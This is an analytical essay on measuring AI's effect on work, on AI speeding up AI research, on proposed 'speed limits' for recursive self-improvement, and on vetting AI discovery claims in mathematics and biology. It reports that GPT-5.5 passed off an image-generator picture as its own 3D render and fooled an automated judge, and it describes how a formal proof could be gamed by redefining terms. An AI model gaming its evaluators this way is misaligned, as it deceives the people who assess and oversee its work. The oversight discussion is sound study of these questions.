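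The amount of new software can also rise without a rise in useful software. Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had risen broadly since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data exclude software that companies build for their own use, so they would not capture the gains at a company like the one He and colleagues studied.

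### Tests built from paid work

Another approach is to build the test from paid jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%.

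The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the best rate by July 2026 at 15.8%, from Anthropic's Fable 5. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave the top score as 16.1%. These models predate GPT-6 Astra, so the current rate may well be higher.

Some of the rise probably comes from better test conditions. The new models had more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. The default budget was $50 per project, but Fable 5 had $150 because its tokens cost more. Comparisons among the three newest models are therefore more reliable than comparisons with the 2025 models, though the rise is probably too large for test conditions to explain all of it.

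The scores also depend on human judges. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. The automated judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the rate from human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a render of its own crude 3D model, and a judge has to open the 3D model to notice. The automated judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it would have been adequate for identifying the best system, but it would have been badly wrong about how much work that system can do.

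Mazeika and colleagues note that in 2025 AI was already close to human parity on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, while no agent could pass more than 2.5% of the projects in their Remote Labor Index. GDPval uses tasks common to many professions, such as writing and administrative work, while the Remote Labor Index uses whole projects, many of them visual, so AI can be close to human parity on the first and fail almost completely on the second. Scores on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* fall in between. Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% of its 122 professional tasks and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%, a difference of four tasks.

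None of these percentages is a share of jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to become more useful as its scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index rise, but they think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can take over a profession. The Remote Labor Index is probably easier for AI than freelance work as a whole in one respect, because it leaves out projects that require talking to a client, but probably harder in another, because it leaves out back-end programming, where AI is strong.

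The index raises a problem for time horizons as well. Models did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. They failed some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes. Mertens and colleagues (2026) also found that human time only weakly predicts AI success across a wide range of economic tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian list their work among the critiques of time horizons outside software. Human time does predict difficulty on METR's own suite. The results may differ partly because METR's tasks run from a second to 30 hours within a few related fields, while the index mixes very different crafts and has few very short jobs. A "16-hour" horizon describes performance on software tasks and doesn't imply that the same system could complete a 16-hour architecture project.

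### Novices in a biology laboratory

There is much less evidence outside computer work. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people to test whether AI helps novices do biological laboratory work. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of those without it. The trial used AI models from mid-2025.

These percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so a single extra success would have made the groups almost equal. A simple 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. In relative terms, the results are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by more than three quarters or nearly tripling it. The researchers would have needed roughly 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6%. The trial gives reason to doubt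 that the models of 2025 turned most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it can't rule out that they helped a good deal.

### Newer models, wider use and more practice

People usually respond to disappointing results by pointing out that the models were already old when the results came out. This is a strong objection to METR's first trial, which used tools from February to June 2025, because time horizons have since doubled four to six times by METR's own trends. It also applies to the maintainers' reviews and the biology trial, and the rise of the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 15.8% shows how quickly a low score can go out of date. But newer models don't explain the gap between commits and releases. Demirer and colleagues found this gap with every generation of tools, and agents raised releases by only 20% even though they raised lines of code far more than autocomplete did.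 Newer models also don't explain why METR's developers misjudged their own speed, which is a reason to be careful with anyone's estimate of how much AI helps them today.

Slow adoption can explain why better models have little effect on a whole company or economy. It could also explain why nobody has found the new apps yet, and why the company in He and colleagues' study took ten months to double its pull requests even though its tools were free to use. It cannot explain a low score on the Remote Labor Index, where the testers give the work directly to the AI. It doesn't explain the slowdown in METR's first trial either, because the developers used AI on most of the tasks where they were allowed to.

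The effect of practice is harder to assess. He and colleagues found that pull requests rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached roughly twice the earlier level after nine months. METR saw no clear learning effect over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, but that is only about a week of full-time work, so the two results don't conflict. However, the models also improved during those nine months. He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of practice from that of better models by looking for jumps after each new release, but they found an equally large jump after a made-up release date in August 2025, when no new model had come out. They therefore can't tell how much of the gain came from people learning to use AI and how much from better AI. An employer benefits either way, but if most of the gain came from learning, other companies should expect to wait months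 for similar gains, however good the models they start with.

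## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Staff at AI laboratories use the same models they are trying to improve. If a better model helps them build the next one sooner, progress compounds, as in Good's intelligence explosion. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement (RSI), and the shortest timelines for superintelligence depend on it.

A speed-up is not enough to make progress explosive. If AI doubled the pace of research once and for all, a milestone ten years away at the old pace would be five years away, and nothing more would follow. The pace keeps rising only if each generation of models speeds up research by more than the next generation's extra difficulty:

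time to build the next generation = time this one took × *r* ÷ *s*

Here *r* is how many times as much research the next generation of models needs as the current one, and *s* is how many times as fast research goes with the newest models as with the previous ones. Suppose the current generation took 12 months and makes research 1.5 times as fast. If the next needs 1.2 times as much research, it takes 9.6 months. If it needs twice as much, it takes 16 months, so progress slows down even though AI is speeding up the research. The strength of this feedback, which Cunningham and colleagues studied in September 2026, depends on both *r* and *s*. Laboratories' published measures are about *s*, but most are only loosely related to it.

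### Four measures that people treat as one

| What the figure measures | Figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written | Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of work "led" | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026 | Anthropic, with its own models as raters |
| Speed-up on a single task | Claude made a piece of training code run 52 times as fast | Anthropic |
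| Speed-up of overall progress | Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before | METR, from Anthropic's data |

The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over from people. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, a figure that Kwa (2026) analyses. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, people still wrote 1.6 times the earlier total. Much of Claude's code may therefore be code that nobody would otherwise have written, and its value could be high or low.

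Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of work led by Claude, which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Work can count as led by Claude even if a person supervises it. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings, which is a reason for caution about the exact level because automated judges can be lenient. On the Remote Labor Index, an automated judge passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as human judges did. Lenient rating alone probably can't explain such a large rise in the share, unless the rater became much more lenient in those six months.

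In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, of a kind that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that people had to step in on more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. That share doesn't show how much time the agents saved, because stepping in could mean a five-minute correction or three hours of repairs.

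The 52-fold result measures how much faster a program ran, not how much faster a researcher worked. It also depends on how inefficient the original code was. Skilled engineers have already spent years optimizing a laboratory's main training code, so the same model would probably speed it up far less.

### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. In the usual form of his law:

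overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *k*)

If a share *p* of research time is spent on work that becomes *k* times faster, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*). For example, if coding takes 40% of research time and becomes ten times faster, the overall speedup is 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.6 times. Even if coding became instantaneous, the speedup would be only about 1.7 times, because reading, planning, waiting for experiments and interpreting results would take as long as before.

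The law also gives a rough idea of what Anthropic's 26% could mean. If the index measured shares of researchers' time, and the work Claude led took people no time at all, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). But AI also helps with work that people lead. If AI makes coding ten times as fast and the other 60% of research 1.5 times as fast, research overall goes about 2.3 times as fast. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the gain comes from this kind of assistance, so the share of work Claude leads could understate AI's effect.

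Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. When code takes less time to write, they may run experiments that they would once have skipped. Kwa uses this to draw a bolder conclusion from the eightfold rise in code merged at Anthropic. With a fixed mix and coding at 40% of the time, output of every kind, including code, could reach at most 1.7 times its earlier level. Since code output rose eightfold, either the mix has changed or a line of code is worth less than it was. If the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, as Kwa assumes, all the economic models he tries put "researcher uplift", the rise in a researcher's total effective output, above 2 from coding agents alone. He adds that others at METR disagree.

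His assumption about the code is the weak point. In a study by Demirer and colleagues, AI increased the lines of code developers produced far more than the number of software releases. A commenter on Kwa's post described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. If research is similar, some of the extra code at Anthropic went into experiments from which its researchers learned little.

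AI research needs chips for experiments as well as people, so even a correct figure for researcher uplift would not equal the speed-up in overall progress. In a simple model where progress depends equally on research effort and computing power, doubling the effort while computing power stays the same multiplies the rate of progress by the square root of two, or about 1.4.

### What researchers report about themselves

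Staff estimates are much higher than any of these calculations. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

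Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported working a median of three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. The same person can accurately report both. If AI cuts the time a researcher needs to make a chart from two hours to 20 minutes, she works six times as fast, but she gains little if she wouldn't have thought the chart was worth making without AI.

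The same respondents estimated that in March 2025 AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable. METR's trial of experienced programmers, under way that spring, found that AI slowed them down even though they believed it sped them up. The two groups were different, so this doesn't prove the respondents wrong, but it shows that sincere estimates can be wrong even about whether AI speeds work up or slows it down. METR (2026) raised this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey. It also criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its case. METR thought the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

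### Whether the pace has doubled

Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for automated research, and one sign the company looks for is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". The private version, described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

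No available method can tell 1.97 from 2, as the wide interval around METR's November estimate of 1.9 shows. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was therefore a defensible reading of the central estimate, but Anthropic's figures did not show the safe distance from the threshold that the phrase implied. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, reading METR's November report and Anthropic's policy to mean that the company had already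 crossed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

Whether the pace has doubled also depends on which causes of acceleration count. METR's 1.9 covers all causes, and AI's estimated share alone amounts to a speed-up of about 1.7, so a doubling criterion would be almost met for the total but not for AI's own contribution. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its September document for Opus 5.5, and 1.7 in its later document for Haiku 5.5, which left out the newest unreleased models, as Infobae reports. When METR instead included models from every developer, it got 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, in which case part of its apparent acceleration never happened, or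 that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

Progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI links the faster progress since 2024 to the arrival of reasoning models, which was a change in method. In May 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether a new acceleration had begun. The main evidence was one model, Claude Mythos, and an unusually large increase in training computation might have explained it. Six months later, METR used its access to internal data to test that explanation, and it is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

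### Research that a program cannot grade

METR's finding covers "well-specified" tasks, meaning ones that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR acknowledges it could be overstating the acceleration if messier tasks have not sped up in the same way. Choosing a research question, or noticing that a result is too good to be true, is hard to grade automatically.

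In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, published in September 2026, Ramez Naam examined AI companies' own charts and interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, the models became much better at tests without becoming much better at the work those tests are meant to represent. They could still speed up research by writing code for researchers, even if they cannot carry out research tasks alone.

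In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 attempt complete projects, starting from the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two projects are a small sample, and researchers may be strict judges of someone else's answer to their own question. Still, the pattern fits Amdahl's law. If agents can do the engineering in days but a person has to redo the reasoning, the reasoning determines how long the project takes.

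By the autumn, Anthropic's best internal models were ahead of the ones these agents used. But METR found a similar limit in the internal models, which could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

### The case that the loop has begun

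Several people at AI laboratories believe that recursive self-improvement is already under way. Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that it "is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic" (quoted in Singh, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, 2026). The same month, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said that his company was "seeing all these early signs" of it (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026).

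Their case is stronger than the headline percentages suggest, because it doesn't require AI to replace researchers. It requires AI to speed up progress, the faster progress to produce better AI, and the better AI to speed up progress further. METR's estimate supports the first step, and its finding that AI's contribution has grown over time supports the third. METR also saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, chips or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and it is not confident in this conclusion.

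Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, so a loop in this sense is not new. Progress in chips did not become explosive, because each generation was also harder to design. Amodei's statement can therefore be true without implying that superintelligence is near. The short timelines need *s* to stay above *r* for many generations. One year of faster progress at one company is weak evidence for that, though it is more evidence than anyone had a year earlier.

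Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge the evidence, and METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. The second reason is valid if the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research is dangerous, but a company with less to hide about the size of its speed-up could give the same reason.

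### Amodei's speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on the loop to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He defines full recursive self-improvement as a model building its successor with no human involvement. He thinks today's AI cannot do this but may be able to in the near future.

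The speed limit is a waiting period between training a model and using it to improve the next one. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's delay could grow over time. Separately, the company has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

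The rule restricts only the new model, so researchers can keep using the old one while they wait. What they lose is the new model's advantage. If it makes research *g* times as fast as the old model does, then:

research time lost = length of wait × (1 − 1 ÷ *g*)

| Research speed with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1 day | 8 days |
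| 1.5 times as fast | 5 days | 30 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 45 days |

The limit therefore has little effect while each model is only slightly better than the last, and more effect as the feedback gets stronger, which is what such a limit should do. A long wait also leaves researchers further behind if models come quickly. Three of Anthropic's internal models finished training between July and October 2026. At that rate, a 90-day rule would leave researchers working with a model at least one generation behind the newest, and often two.

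Enforcing the rule would require measuring several things that have no agreed measure. An inspector would have to judge whether a model advances the frontier, and a company could present a large improvement as a minor update. The inspector would also need to know when training ended, which is unclear if a company keeps training a model after it becomes useful. The exemption for safety work would be hard to apply because a tool that finds errors in training data can make the next model both safer and more capable, and only the people doing the research may know its purpose.

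The hardest thing for an agency to measure when deciding whether to extend the wait would be how much the new model speeds up research. METR's assessment of Anthropic drew on about 15 interviews and extensive internal data. It took 11 weeks, about as long as the proposed waiting period, and the resulting estimate was still very uncertain. An agency could get a better estimate from an experiment in which the company randomly assigned research projects to the new model or the old one and independent judges assessed the results. But if the company used the new model on projects meant to improve its successor, the experiment would violate the waiting period.

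Most critics think the limit is too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström imagines that superintelligence is six generations of Claude away once the self-improvement loop takes off. Six 14-day waits would then delay it by at most 84 days, and by less if researchers keep working with older models. Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI considers even the longer waits too short and thinks the proposals would let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. Representative Greg Casar repeated his call for a ban.

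Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that regulators do not know how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, so approving models one at a time could give companies official approval for dangerous work. This objection is stronger against the parts of the plan that depend on safety tests than against a fixed wait, which slows the loop whether or not anyone can measure the danger. According to Freedom Bunker, the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam argues that the plan depends on trusting the regulator and would let the leading companies write rules that keep others out.

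Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Congress could test his prediction by drafting the bill Amodei describes and asking Anthropic to support it. Until a law applies to every laboratory, the 14-day wait binds only the company that chose it. Amodei says the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

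## Checking claims of mathematical and scientific discovery

METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's research is moving depends on data that the company keeps private, but when a company announces that AI has discovered something in mathematics or biology, outsiders can usually inspect the result. They often know little about how the AI reached it. In a 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao said that evidence of this kind has mostly "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". According to *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, Tao complains that companies announce successes but not failures, and that they often leave out the cost and the number of attempts. He also complains that it is unclear how much mathematicians guided the AI and how much of the solution was already in the literature.

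A claim that "AI discovered X" therefore has five parts that readers can check separately:

| Check | What a reader needs to know |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the proof or experiment is sound |
| Novelty | Whether anyone already had the result, published or not |
| Choice of problem | Who picked it, and whether they did so before the AI succeeded |
| Human help | What hints, methods or corrections people supplied |
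| Unreported failures | How many other problems and attempts there were, and what they cost |

### Ten Erdős problems in October 2025

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that the mathematician Mark Sellke had described them more carefully as "listed as open". Bloom called Weil's version "a dramatic misrepresentation". Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) explains that "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he knew of no paper with a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers with solutions, and Weil deleted his post.

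The claim failed because the solutions, though sound, were already in the literature. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, went further and wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them. This undervalues the search, since the man who runs the catalogue had missed the same papers. AI tools later helped move about 100 problems into the site's "solved" column, but mostly through literature searches of this kind, which are poor evidence that a model can invent proofs.

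Bloom judged some later results very differently. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom calls this result and AI's solutions to two other Erdős problems a "watershed moment". All three problems were famous in their fields, and mathematicians had published many papers and partial results on them, so an overlooked solution was unlikely. He still thinks that many of the other Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only a small change to a well-known technique, so a count of solved Erdős problems combines famous problems with obscure ones.

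### Sixty-eight problems on a fixed budget

In August 2026 Epoch AI asked Bloom to choose the most interesting and difficult problems still open. He picked 68, each important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and must submit a proof or disproof in Lean, the computer-checkable language of the Riemann proof. The model has no internet access or human guidance, and Epoch reports every failure.

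An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable solved none. The number for Astra depends on what counts:

| What counts | Solved by Astra | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per problem, up to $300 | 2 | roughly $20,000 in total |
| The same attempts, including one success that went over budget | 3 | up to $572 per attempt |
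| All attempts, with larger budgets and varied software | 5 | over $220,000 in total |

The middle row comes from a pricing mistake. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch calculated its costs using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Astra disproved one conjecture at a true cost of $405, and Epoch left that result out of the official score.

The total cost per solved problem was about $10,000 in the official run and at least $44,000 across all attempts. The cheapest successful attempt cost $47. A headline that AI had solved an open problem for $47 would be accurate, but it would omit, among other things, 172 failed attempts at 56 other problems.

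Two successes against none is weak evidence that Astra is better than any one of its rivals. If two equally able models solved two problems between them, the same model would solve both about half the time. The repeated attempts are more convincing, because Astra solved the same two problems in all ten of its attempts at them, each time for less than $300, while the other four models failed at both. Astra was less reliable on the three other problems it solved, succeeding in two of four attempts at one and one of three attempts at each of the other two.

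The conjecture that went over budget dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can fall below any given fraction of 2ⁿ if the set is big enough. Unlike the ten solutions of 2025, this result was new, and a mathematician had singled out the problem beforehand.

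The Lean requirement may make the scores too low. OpenAI's proof about unit distances took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, largely because it had to build up a deep result that Lean's library lacked. A model could find a correct argument and run out of money while translating it into Lean.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit, and OpenAI's proof concludes that it can.

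The announcement met with suspicion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, contrasted OpenAI's press call with the machine-checkable proofs that rival mathematicians had published. But by 22 September, mathematicians believed that the 166-page proof was technically correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). The Clay Institute requires publication followed by at least two years of scrutiny, so it could not have accepted the proof by December 2026. OpenAI does not intend to claim the institute's prize.

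People chose the problem, and they had a hint. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that OpenAI began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved a related problem. (Alpöge released the Riemann proof two months later.) Buckmaster and Alpöge's result actually concerned the forced Euler equations, a different model of fluids, and OpenAI acknowledges that they got that result first. Even without a proof, a rumour can help a company judge where a large effort is likely to succeed. The mathematician Martin Hairer said that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next of the seven Millennium Prize problems to be solved.

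There were also rumours about where the proof came from. Howlett (2026) reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

About 10,000 agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and another model took 17 hours to translate it into Lean. The agents produced roughly 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, out of about 300 billion on all the problems OpenAI attempted. Calculating the system's success rate requires knowing how the attempts on the other problems ended as well.

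Mathematicians may also learn very little from a correct proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that the paper "is not written for humans" but could help the field after serious rewriting. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal signed a statement complaining of "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI responded by setting up an independent group to help review and share results. The proof is still evidence of what AI can do, but the complaint weakens the claim that such proofs are already speeding up mathematics, because mathematicians can build only on ideas they understand.

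### What a Lean proof guarantees

Lean has a small core program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the steps before it and from a few basic axioms. If a proof passes, the formal statement it proves is true, barring a bug in Lean. Epoch expects false passes to be extremely rare.

However, the check is useful only if the statement and its definitions match the original problem. A dishonest submitter could redefine "prime number" to mean only 2, then validly prove that every prime is even. Epoch therefore uses a tool called Comparator, which starts from a trusted copy of the problem and rejects any submission that proves a different statement, alters a definition or adds an axiom.

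A formal statement written in good faith can still differ from what mathematicians meant. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project by Tsoukalas and colleagues, whose agent worked through 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. The nine statements covered seven problems, and the agent had unambiguously settled only four of them. One of the others asked about the "density" of a set, a word with several technical meanings. The agent disproved the conjecture under one meaning and proved it under another, and a third version is still open. Although Lean had checked all nine proofs, the result can be reported as either nine statements resolved or four problems settled.

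Nor can Lean judge whether a result matters. That takes experts, and experts are scarce compared with the volume of AI output.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, many with Lean proofs. TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reported OpenAI's warning that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

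Bloom chose his 68 problems before the release, so his list gives outsiders some idea of how important the manuscripts are. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the problems by 29 October, many through OpenAI's release, so the 722 manuscripts are not all trivial. But the other 51 problems were still open, and outsiders can't calculate a success rate without knowing which problems OpenAI tried and how much it spent. The rise from five to 17 solved problems in two months is also not a rise in a benchmark score, because Epoch's budget did not apply.

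The First Proof project shows how much work a proper review takes. Mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research that they had solved but never published, and the organisers ran four AI systems on them. Thirty referees then assessed 39 submissions, two or three referees to each, without knowing who or what had written them. They considered novelty, clarity and the accuracy of citations as well as correctness. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, which is good independent evidence that AI can prove research-level results. At two or three referees each, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need between 1,444 and 2,166 reports. Lean can do much of the work of checking correctness, but specialists could hardly have assessed the whole collection by December.

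AI companies' own reports of perfect scores on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad raise fewer difficulties. The organisers choose the problems and know the answers, so nobody disputes their choice or claims a new discovery. But a self-reported score lacks an independent marker. The contest has six problems worth seven points each, and students lose points for gaps in their reasoning. Official graders would hold the AI to the same standard. Unless they supervised the run, though, they couldn't tell how many attempts the company had discarded or whether an employee had picked the best one.

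### Anthropic's enzyme system

Biology has no equivalent of Lean. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, though people did all the laboratory work. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the company's scientists gave "only high-level direction". They chose the type of enzyme to look for, reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA, and supplied five examples. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents then searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked 20 to examine more closely. One agent noticed a string of repeated DNA next to an enzyme gene and a gene for an unknown protein. The pattern resembles CRISPR,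 the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

The evidence so far supports a modest version of the claim. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues show in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the repeats are highly active during infection and appear as separate pieces of RNA. Nobody knows what the system does, and no outside scientists had reviewed the paper when Anthropic released it. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that the resemblance to CRISPR is structural and doesn't show that the system can edit genes.

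A 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described part of the system, namely one such enzyme and the stretch of DNA beside it. Anthropic acknowledged that others had identified the enzyme. It claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes even that. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint from *The New York Times*, reports that he and his colleagues had studied these systems for four years. They had identified the repeats and the protein more than a year earlier but had not published. For the last three of those years they had regularly used Claude and had shared a draft paper, a draft of Mestre's dissertation and unpublished details with it. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer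 in San Francisco, confirmed that many people in the field knew of the systems. *The New York Times* reviewed messages and other records that seem to show Claude was extensively involved in Mestre's research.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them. Both accounts of novelty can be true, because Mestre may have been the first to find the full system and Anthropic the first to publish it.

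It is harder to settle whether Claude reached the result independently. Yoon and colleagues cite session records in which Claude examines the DNA directly and remarks on the unusual repeats. These records are evidence that Claude did the analysis, but a model that had learned of the pattern in training might also look more closely at the right place. Mestre found it striking that Claude had chosen the same 2022 experiment his group had analysed. He also accepts that "coincidences happen", since researchers in the field do similar things, and that he can't be sure Anthropic's AI relied on his work. An independent examiner could search Claude's training data for Mestre's drafts and for "jumbotrons", his group's nickname for the enzymes. Anthropic could also publish its exact prompts, which its report left out, and say what happened to the other 19 candidates.
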